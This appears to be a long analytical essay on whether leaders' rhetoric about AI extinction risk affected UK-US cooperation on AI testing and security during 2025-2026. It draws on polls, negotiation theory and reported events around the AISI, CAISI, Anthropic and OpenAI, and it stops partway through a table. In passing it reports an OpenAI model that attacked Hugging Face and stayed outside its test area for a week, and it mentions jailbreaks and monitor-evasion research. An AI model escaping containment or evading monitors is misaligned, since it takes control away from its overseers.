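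The comparison is not clean, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. But it fits what Trippenbach and colleagues found, because people in both cases responded to something concrete. Participants in the first round also supported six specific policies, such as making companies report incidents and build in a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is awkward for campaigners like Berger. If that is typical, politicians can win support for such rules without frightening people. They might still need fear to make AI a top issue, though Jain's poll suggests that even a belief in extinction is not enough by itself.

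Longer arguments can change people's views considerably. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% said that the risk should be a global priority, which suggests that the event did not make them fatalistic. However, these people had chosen to attend, and their estimates were already high beforehand.

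### American and British opinion

Pollsters seldom ask Americans and Britons the same questions. Lundgren and Tallberg did so in December 2025, when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of seven countries, including the United States and Britain. Participants chose between pairs of invented policies that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or the companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Researchers can work out from many such choices how much each feature matters to people.

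Safety mattered most. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Both Britons and Americans preferred safety, and both preferred government control to company control. Britons also preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference. Americans were therefore closer to indifference than to the hostility of Trump's speech at the UN. (The policies dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, so people might answer differently about extinction.)

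Americans also seem to care less about the race with China than their leaders do. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reported that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead.

By September concern was widespread in America. In a poll for Politico, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. But 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

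How many Americans want to halt AI depends heavily on the question. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket* reports a Politico poll in which 48% favoured suspending development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports, in its title, that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

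The ten-point gap between Jain's 27% from early summer and the 37% who told Politico in September that the risk was seriously high or almost certain is not good evidence that the warnings raised concern, because the two polls used different questions and sampled different groups. Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The warnings may have increased fear of catastrophe without affecting what people expected from AI day to day.

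In Britain, concern about AI was rising by the week of Coxon's resignation, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons disliked the big AI companies. Yet half of Britons were using AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. So alarm has not driven the public away from the technology, though some people might have used it more without the warnings.

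### Party loyalty

Republicans and Democrats started with similar views on AI risk. In late 2025, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought AI would threaten humanity's future, and majorities of both wanted strict regulation, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The gap was slightly wider in Politico's September poll, in which 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. But the two polls asked different questions, and Politico's results appeared only two days after Trump began calling the danger a hoax.

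His words could still have an effect over time. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research suggesting that voters tend to take their view of a new technology from the leaders they already support. The most relevant experiments on international agreements concern trade. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans about an invented free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it. People supported the deal less when they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it. An AI treaty would probably lose Republican support in the same way if Trump campaigned against it.

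Opinion of AI companies has already split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies about equally well in 2024, but that by May 2026 Republicans viewed them more favorably and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them.

The wording of a proposal may matter as much as who supports it. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Trump would presumably call such an agreement a "globalist scheme", but some of his voters might like it if a politician described it as a way to restrain China.

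### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Philip Ball, a British science writer, thinks extinction talk helps the companies it appears to criticise. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. But he argues that even sincere alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship" by making the product sound powerful. It can also, he argues, hide present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes. His later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that the industry had set the terms of the debate by encouraging a myth that its engineers are geniuses whose work the rest of us can't understand.

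He also thinks the usual way of telling these stories lets companies off too lightly. Journalists widely reported that the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the usual safeguards were off and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time, he writes, if they had been paying attention. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less convincing as an argument about danger, because engineers are unlikely to switch off a model if they don't know it has got out. Ahmed cited reports that the model had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised.

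*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of the broader charge, that extinction talk causes hype and investment and that the hype then distracts people from present harms. The first step is doubtful because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the fear. The second is doubtful because companies also worry about present harms, which can damage their brands. The paper concedes, however, that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms.

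If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they are going badly. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Ball's argument is stronger if it is about investors, who may buy shares in a company they find frightening.

His suspicion is common enough that politicians should consider it when they give warnings, even if it is wrong. Engagious' conservative participants were unmoved by AI executives' fears but took notice of what an AI system had done. British ministers would probably persuade more sceptics by describing the Hugging Face attack or AISI's own test results than by repeating that the people building AI are afraid of it.

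## By what routes could a leader's words change cooperation between two governments?

Negotiators, civil servants, AI companies and other governments, as well as voters, listen to what leaders say about AI, and their responses could increase or reduce cooperation. A leader's words could limit the leader's later choices, influence what officials work on, or rule out some wording in joint texts. They could also affect which governments companies trust with their models, and which country other countries follow. Words and cooperation may also seem connected only because something else affects both.

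### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a "two-level game", in which a leader negotiates both with foreign governments and with the people at home whose consent a deal needs. Those people can include legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the public. Putnam used "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs, formal or informal, so his model covers a G20 declaration on which no parliament votes.

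A government's win-set is the range of deals it could get accepted at home. Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that possible agreements on AI rules lie on a scale from 0 (no common rules) to 10 (binding limits). Britain can accept anything from 4 to 8 and the United States anything from 0 to 5, so they could agree on anything from 4 to 5. Then the president gives a speech rejecting global control of AI. His supporters, who had paid little attention to the subject, turn against any agreement that looks like it, and the American range shrinks to 0 to 3. No deal is now possible, although Britain's range is the same and nobody has learned anything new about AI. The speech does not affect cooperation on cyber defence, which has a separate scale.

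| Invented negotiation | Britain can accept | US can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules, before the speech | 4 to 8 | 0 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Common rules, after the speech | 4 to 8 | 0 to 3 | None |
| Cyber defence, before and after | 3 to 9 | 2 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

If the speech had cut the American range only to 0 to 4, the only possible deal would have been at 4, the one with the weakest rules. Putnam pointed out that a small win-set helps a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nothing more generous would get through at home. It helps only while the two ranges still meet. So some harsh talk may be an attempt to get a better deal, but it can accidentally rule out any deal.

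Alarming language can also prevent a deal. If Burnham persuaded British voters that anything below 6 would be a betrayal, Britain's range would become 6 to 8, which would not overlap even with the original American range.

Putnam thought a leader who denounces foreigners to look firm may have "irreversible effects on constituents' attitudes", which then make a compromise harder. Publicity also tends to draw in people who would lose little if the talks failed, and he thought most citizens of a self-sufficient country like the United States were in that position.

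But words can also widen a win-set. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam argued that each government had a faction that already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to get it. American negotiators invited other countries to press them harder. British warnings could likewise help Bessent and others in Washington who seem open to regulation. They could also provoke a backlash, which Putnam considered more likely when the public sees the foreign country as an adversary.

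Leaders' own preferences can also matter more than the public's. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them. American polls on AI suggest that many voters would accept quite strict rules, so Trump may be rejecting deals that he could win support for at home. In that case his UN speech revealed a limit that already existed, and the invented example is wrong to treat the speech as creating it.

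### Commitments that are costly to break

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader faces at home for going back on a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts, so a bluffer has reason to give up early, and a leader who keeps escalating is probably not bluffing. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down.

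If something similar happens with AI, Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme of control" has made it harder for him to sign the Manchester Compact. American negotiators would refuse wording they would have accepted before the speech, and would cite the speech as their reason. If he signed anyway, his supporters would complain both that the rules were bad and that he had broken his word.

Those two complaints are very hard to separate. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises after 1945 and found hardly any. The clearest evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use force. They found no clear case of this, although they deliberately chose crises that should have suited the theory.

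The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to distinguish an audience cost, which a leader suffers for going back on his word, from public dislike of the policy itself. President John F. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and he and his brother agreed in private that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing about them. But 70% of Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba before they knew about the missiles, so Kennedy would probably have suffered for looking weak whatever he had said. Similarly, a Trump supporter who hates foreign rules would object to the compact even if Trump had never mentioned it.

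Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of. Trump's phrase is vague in this way, because he could sign a G20 text and deny that it was globalist, a scheme or control. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. A serious AI accident would give Trump plenty of new information to point to.

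In a survey experiment by Michael Tomz, people punished imaginary leaders substantially for empty threats, though Snyder and Borghard suspect that the survey made the broken threat more noticeable than ordinary news would. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that Tomz found no evidence that presidents can control the size of these "audience costs" before fighting starts, although leaders in Fearon's model raise them step by step. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports research in which people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about the country's reputation. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018), researchers were still debating whether audience costs exist and how to detect them.

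Nearly all of this work concerns threats in crises that could lead to war. Neither refusing to sign an agreement nor promising one is such a threat, so the research is little help in estimating how large the effect would be for AI.

Trump's record suggests that a leader's public statements may have little effect on his later decisions. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 9 October his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). He evidently didn't feel bound by his earlier statement. This is an imperfect test, because a domestic reporting rule is much easier to reconcile with "America first" than a global agreement would be.

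### What officials may work on

Civil servants sometimes act on a leader's words without a written order. When a president calls a danger a hoax, an American official planning joint work with AISI can guess that a project named after that danger will cause trouble. If the official drops the project, the speech has changed the cooperation. But the official may change only the project's name, so that an experiment on whether models evade their monitors could continue as research on "reliability" or "cybersecurity".

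To tell which has happened, someone would have to compare the experiments, not just their titles, from before and after September 2026. Staff instructions that quoted the president would be even better evidence. Instructions older than the hoax posts would not count, because the posts can't have caused them. For example, Lutnick told the American center to resist foreign regulation in June 2025, fifteen months before the posts.

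Officials can also resist what a leader says. Putnam argued that the people at the top of a government disagree on nearly all important issues. An agency that values British test results, for example, may interpret the president's words as narrowly as it can. Officials may instead censor themselves, which is harder to detect because a project that nobody dares to propose leaves no record.

### What the two governments can write down

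A joint declaration needs wording that both leaders can accept. After Trump's speech, American drafters would probably avoid anything resembling "global control", while Burnham could hardly present a text as a success if it left out human control of AI. The drafters could look for wording vague enough to suit both leaders, like "issues of control" at Bletchley. They could also leave the subject out, or the two governments could publish separate statements.

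Putnam gives one reason why governments argue over the wording of non-binding summit declarations. Leaders quote the declarations at home to justify their policies, and summit participants believed that a declaration contrary to a government's policy would help its opponents. For example, a senator who wanted compulsory safety tests could support the case by quoting a G20 text that Trump had signed.

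Successive drafts of a joint declaration would be the best evidence of whether a leader's words changed it. If a phrase survived until a leader attacked it in public and was then removed at that government's request, the leader's words probably mattered. If American negotiators had already been striking the phrase out for a year, the leader was only announcing what they were doing. A weaker declaration also need not mean weaker testing, since scientists can exchange results without one.

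### Which governments get the models

If the president publicly scorns British policy, American companies could stop helping Britain test their AI without anyone telling them to. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so companies gain something by taking part. But they take part voluntarily, and an American company also needs the goodwill of its own government, which can cancel contracts or restrict exports. It may decide that helping Britain is not worth that risk.

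What British leaders say could also matter. A threat of legislation might make a company more cautious about what it shows officials, or persuade it to cooperate so that the law seems unnecessary. A warning about catastrophe might appeal to a company whose own leaders give the same warning.

If companies respond to speeches, access to their models should change after a speech without any government request, most of all at the companies that depend most on that government. The dispute of September 2026 does not fit this well. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, so the companies did not have to interpret a speech to know what it wanted. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

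The dates also don't fit the idea that Trump's remarks prompted the request. Ed Davey asked Burnham about a withheld Anthropic model on 9 September, the day before Trump first dismissed the extinction warnings. The request looked like a consequence of Trump's hoax posts because news of it came out on 24 September, ten days after them.

### Whom other countries follow

Burnham wants countries to accept the norm (a shared standard of proper behaviour) that humans must keep control of AI. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argued in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that norms have a life cycle, with different motives at each stage. At first, a few committed people and governments persuade others. Once enough countries have joined, the rest follow largely to be respectable, and eventually nobody discusses the norm because everyone takes it for granted. They also thought that some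 countries matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States is plainly one of these countries for frontier AI, so Trump's opposition could hold the norm back even if few other leaders agreed with him.

Some events that autumn look like other countries aligning with Britain. The European Union called for global rules in the week that Trump dismissed the extinction warnings, as Constantin reported, and Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted his attitude with worry in Europe and China. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the agreement includes sharing more information about frontier AI risks and exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

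None of this shows that speeches win followers. The Canadian agreement renewed an existing partnership. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, which suggests that Britain attracts partners with its expertise as much as its language. Better evidence would be an undecided government that chose a side soon after a speech and cited the speech as its reason.

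If more countries followed Britain, its cooperation with Washington could grow or shrink. American officials might join the group to keep others from writing the standards without them, or they might see it as the scheme Trump had warned about.

### Three rival explanations

A leader's words may be cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. Putnam wrote that leaders can say different things at home and abroad, but that "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". If Trump's posts were cheap talk, joint work should have carried on regardless. In October the administration reversed its request about AISI, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times, and Trump had not retracted anything he had said about the hoax. That fits cheap talk fairly well, but cheap talk can't explain why the administration made the request in the first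 place.

A leader's interests might explain both what he says and what he does. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported that Trump's priority is to keep the United States ahead of China. That gives him a reason both to dismiss the warnings and to control which foreigners use the best American models. His language and his restrictions would then appear together without either causing the other.

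The events of June and October count against the idea that Britain loses access when its leaders use alarming words. In June 2026 Trump ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreign nationals, and his government gave national security as the reason (Alencar, 2026, *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users forces Anthropic to suspend models*). Starmer's government asked for an exemption for Britain, and Washington said there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Washington refused even though British ministers had not yet gone back to talking about catastrophe. In October it restored AISI's access, less than three weeks after Burnham had called for global standards at the UN. If tone decided who got access, one would expect the opposite results. But these are only two cases, and the June order was much broader than the September request.

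However, interests don't fully explain what leaders say. On Sunday 13 September Trump said "we can put guardrails", and by Monday he was writing about a hoax, though America's lead over China had not changed overnight. Sudden changes like that are useful to researchers because any change in cooperation in the following weeks is more likely to come from the words than from a change in interests.

The influence could also run the other way, with Britain choosing its language to protect its access to American models. Darren Jones's remark about staying "in lock step" with Washington suggests that ministers think about this. Some of the timing fits this explanation. Narayan complained about "doomerism" on 1 October, while the American request was in force. Ten days later, as news of the reversal came out, Britain was preparing to call for international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for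 AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan spoke about "the age of super intelligence" the next day, and by December he was suggesting that he worried about extinction.

Britain may well soften some remarks to protect its access, but that explains only part of what its ministers said. Burnham made his UN speech after Anthropic had withheld a model, which was a particularly bad time to annoy Washington. Ministers must have planned the October announcements before they could be sure of the reversal. The AISI directors' letter is a simpler explanation for the stronger language at the end of November.

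### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation could be true at once. They do make different predictions, though, about what happens when only one thing changes.

| What to look for | If words change cooperation | If words are cheap talk | If interests drive both | If Britain adjusts its words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | A speech comes before a change in joint work | Joint work does not follow speeches | A change in trade, security or the race with China comes first | A threat to access comes before softer British language |
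| Trump softens his tone and his interests stay the same | Cooperation improves | No change | No change | British ministers speak more freely only if access looks safer |
| American interests change and the language stays the same | Little change | No prediction | Cooperation changes | British language changes if access is at stake |
| Reasons in internal documents | Officials cite speeches | Officials ignore speeches | Officials cite China, security or profit | British officials soften drafts to protect access |

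Internal documents would be the most direct evidence, but governments may not release them for decades. A more practical test is to compare joint research on loss of control with joint research on hacking. Trump has dismissed the idea of AI escaping human control, while his government takes hacking seriously. Research on loss of control also reveals few commercial or military secrets, so he has little commercial or military reason to stop it. If that research shrinks while joint work on hacking continues, his words are the most likely cause. If Washington instead restricts the models that are best at hacking and leaves research on loss of control alone, commercial or military interests are a better explanation. The comparison should use projects on models that both institutes already have, because a decision to withhold a new model would stop both kinds of research.

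## Has practical cooperation on testing and security followed the rhetoric?

Cooperation on testing and security has mostly not followed the rhetoric. The two institutes kept testing American models through 2025, while politicians in both countries were complaining about fearful talk. The serious interruptions came in June and September 2026, when the US government restricted who could use or test the newest models. As far as an outsider can tell, leaders' statements about extinction did not prompt either restriction.

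### 2024: joint tests

On 1 April 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. They promised to work towards a common approach to testing, to exchange staff, and to test at least one publicly available model together.

The Americans benefited first from cooperation on testing. In June, Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, which MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* described as a rare move. The British testers passed their results to Washington. The American institute had no formal access of its own until August, when NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it major new models before and after release.

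Late that year the institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They tested whether the models could help with dangerous biology, hack computers, and do the kind of programming used in AI research. Each institute ran its own tests, so a flaw in one team's method was less likely to mislead both.

Claude solved 32.5% of forty public hacking puzzles that the American testers used, and o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Three of the puzzles o1 solved were cryptography puzzles that no other model in the comparison had solved. More worryingly, when the testers tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) on Claude, they usually got answers it should have refused to give.

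### What survived the change of tone

Vance gave his speech in Paris in February 2025, and by June both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, but testing continued. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes AISI's September announcement of a UK–US partnership on model security, for which developers gave testers deep access to their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported that autumn that they were working voluntarily with both institutes to strengthen their safeguards.

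By OpenAI's own account, the testing was substantive. CAISI's testers found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a known trick could take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a working day. Meanwhile, AISI's testers were attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons.

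The institutes cooperated somewhat differently in 2025. In 2024 they issued a joint report on each model, whereas the companies' accounts from 2025 mostly describe each institute testing separately. That looks like a looser arrangement, but might also be a sensible way for two small teams to divide the work.

What this shows about the effect of rhetoric is less clear. Both governments had by then redefined the institutes' work as security, which includes stopping people from using a chatbot to build a weapon. Vance and Lutnick therefore had the least reason to object to the tests that survived. Research on loss of control would have been a better test of whether their words mattered, but the companies' announcements were mainly about misuse.

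Testing grew in the first half of 2026. In April, AISI examined a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which Narayan called the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed agreements with more companies in May, covering tests before and after release. By then it had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match CAISI's new instructions. Even after Burnham took office, Narayan told Sandle,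 a Reuters reporter, that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model.

Some cooperation doesn't depend on access to unreleased models. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. The White House could tell a company to withhold a model from AISI, but it would have a hard time getting American laboratories to stop using free software they already have.

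### June: the export order

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time the government had extended such controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The order covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Read literally, it also covered AISI's British testers.

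Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the Trump administration's order and shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a possible jailbreak that made Fable reveal information about software security flaws, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order.

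People close to the matter said that agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it days earlier. If so, political leaders overruled the government's own testers within a week. The order did not cover OpenAI's models, although Anthropic argued that they could do much the same thing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that the order stopped allies from using the restricted models for cyber defence just when they were supposed to be doing so.

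Starmer's government spent a weekend unsuccessfully lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The New York Post ran a similar story, reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), in which an American official said that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical".

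*US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026) reports that the British government denied that Starmer had sought an exemption. The denial might not cover approaches by officials, who can raise a matter without the prime minister asking for anything. Two newspapers gave similar accounts, so some sort of British approach seems likely, but it remains disputed.

If the American official's explanation is right, though, how Britain asked made little difference, because his objection applied to every ally, whatever its leaders had said about AI.

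The Commerce Department first let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach "volatile" and argued that it undercut global safety efforts.

American customers soon faced limits too. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, also made the September request about AISI. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations that got their most sensitive models early, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.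 The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. So when Britain's testers lost their place in September, the administration had already spent three months taking control of who got the newest models first.

### September: who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model first, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper said no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

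Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials suspected American companies were becoming more protectionist and aligning with Trump. Some feared that only the US government would review frontier AI. In public, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving AISI out, but there was a hint in its launch announcement, which said, as Stan noted, that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners. On 24 September, Politico reported the request from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

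A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable motive, because if a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government will want to patch its own software before anyone else has the model, including allies. It is a weaker reason for withholding the model from AISI, whose testers report the flaws they find to the developers, which helps Americans too.

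The official also gave a blunter reason, which was that the developers were American and Washington already had a policy of going first "with every new frontier model".

It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Butcher wrote that it did. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says the same but dates the request to late September, more than three weeks after Anthropic had launched the model without AISI. A request made that late could not have caused the decision. Either it was made earlier than reported, or Anthropic held the model back before being asked, perhaps guessing what Washington would want. The company had good reason to be careful after the ninety-minute deadline in June.

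The official's reference to a standing policy suggests the request was older. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release in the first days of September. This fits a policy of withholding every new model from AISI until Washington had finished testing it only if American testers had already examined Astra. They may have done so, since the policy set the order of testing and did not necessarily exclude Britain permanently.

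On 22 September, the day of the UN speeches, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood these to be the models Washington wanted to examine before AISI did. Because they were released publicly, AISI could presumably test them afterwards as a customer, but by then anyone else could already exploit any dangerous flaw.

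Outsiders gave different explanations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that the Mythos decision was "just the start of what is to come". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer on the American side of the argument, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system, which he said left AISI with "no teeth".

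McBride's explanation fits the events best. To support Byrne's, we would need evidence that the White House treated Britain worse than other countries, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. It had only begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks. Newton-Rex was right that AISI can't compel anyone, but a British law that compelled Anthropic would have put it in a difficult position if the US government was asking for the opposite.

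### October: the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its objection, so AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher's summary of the story credits private lobbying by Narayan. If that is right, quiet diplomacy succeeded in October after reportedly failing in June. The October concession was easier to make because the White House only had to withdraw a request about one trusted group of testers, whereas an exemption in June would have lifted a new legal restriction for a whole country.

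Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, so it measures how long the public knew about the request. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, which makes forty days. The request itself may have begun or ended before the newspapers found out.

The reversal also gave Britain less than the word "restored" implies. As The Straits Times put it, developers could now share models with AISI without running afoul of the administration. They were not required to do so. When the Mythos story broke, The Next Web suggested judging the matter by Anthropic's next frontier launch, and Opus 5.5 reportedly failed that test within two weeks. Launches after the October reversal are a fairer test of whether AISI has regained its old position.

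### The defence partnership

In a single sentence at the UN, Burnham announced only that Britain was "developing" the partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, Stan reported. It is unclear which agencies would take part, what they would share or when they would start.

British and American intelligence agencies have worked together since the Second World War, and they were already dealing with AI-enabled hacking. A partnership could add something useful, such as a promise of early access to the models best at finding security flaws, or it could be a new label for existing work. The word "developing" is consistent with either outcome, and also with the partnership never happening.

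Burnham announced the partnership just as the White House was asking American companies to keep their models from his government's testers. The two moves could be consistent, because in both cases Washington could be deciding what Britain gets and when, and it may be more willing to share a defence than the model behind it.

### December: a shared secret about cryptography

On 5 December, ten weeks after the UN speeches, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This gave the two governments serious security information to share. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public was in no immediate danger.

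The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codes and codebreaking, had already urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement three days later.

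The Americans then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It must have received more than a brief notice to say that with confidence.

This is the best evidence that intelligence cooperation survived the autumn's quarrel. A weakness in the codes that other countries rely on is among the most valuable secrets a government can have, and Washington shared at least part of this one within days of Burnham telling MPs that AI had reached a tipping point.

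It is weaker evidence about AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has cooperated closely with the NSA for decades and has its own intelligence to offer in return. Trump's officials had also always accepted this kind of danger as real, since broken cryptography helps hackers and spies whether or not anyone loses control of an AI system. And Britain heard second, from the US government, which is the order Washington had wanted for new models in September.

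### Which explanation fits?

| Period | What leaders and ministers were saying | What happened to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2024 | Both governments had accepted at Bletchley that AI could do catastrophic harm | The institutes signed an agreement and tested two models together |
| February–October 2025 | Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and Clark criticised doomsday talk | Both institutes went on testing the safeguards of American models |
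| April–May 2026 | Kendall stressed economic and military power | AISI tested Mythos early, and CAISI signed agreements with more companies |
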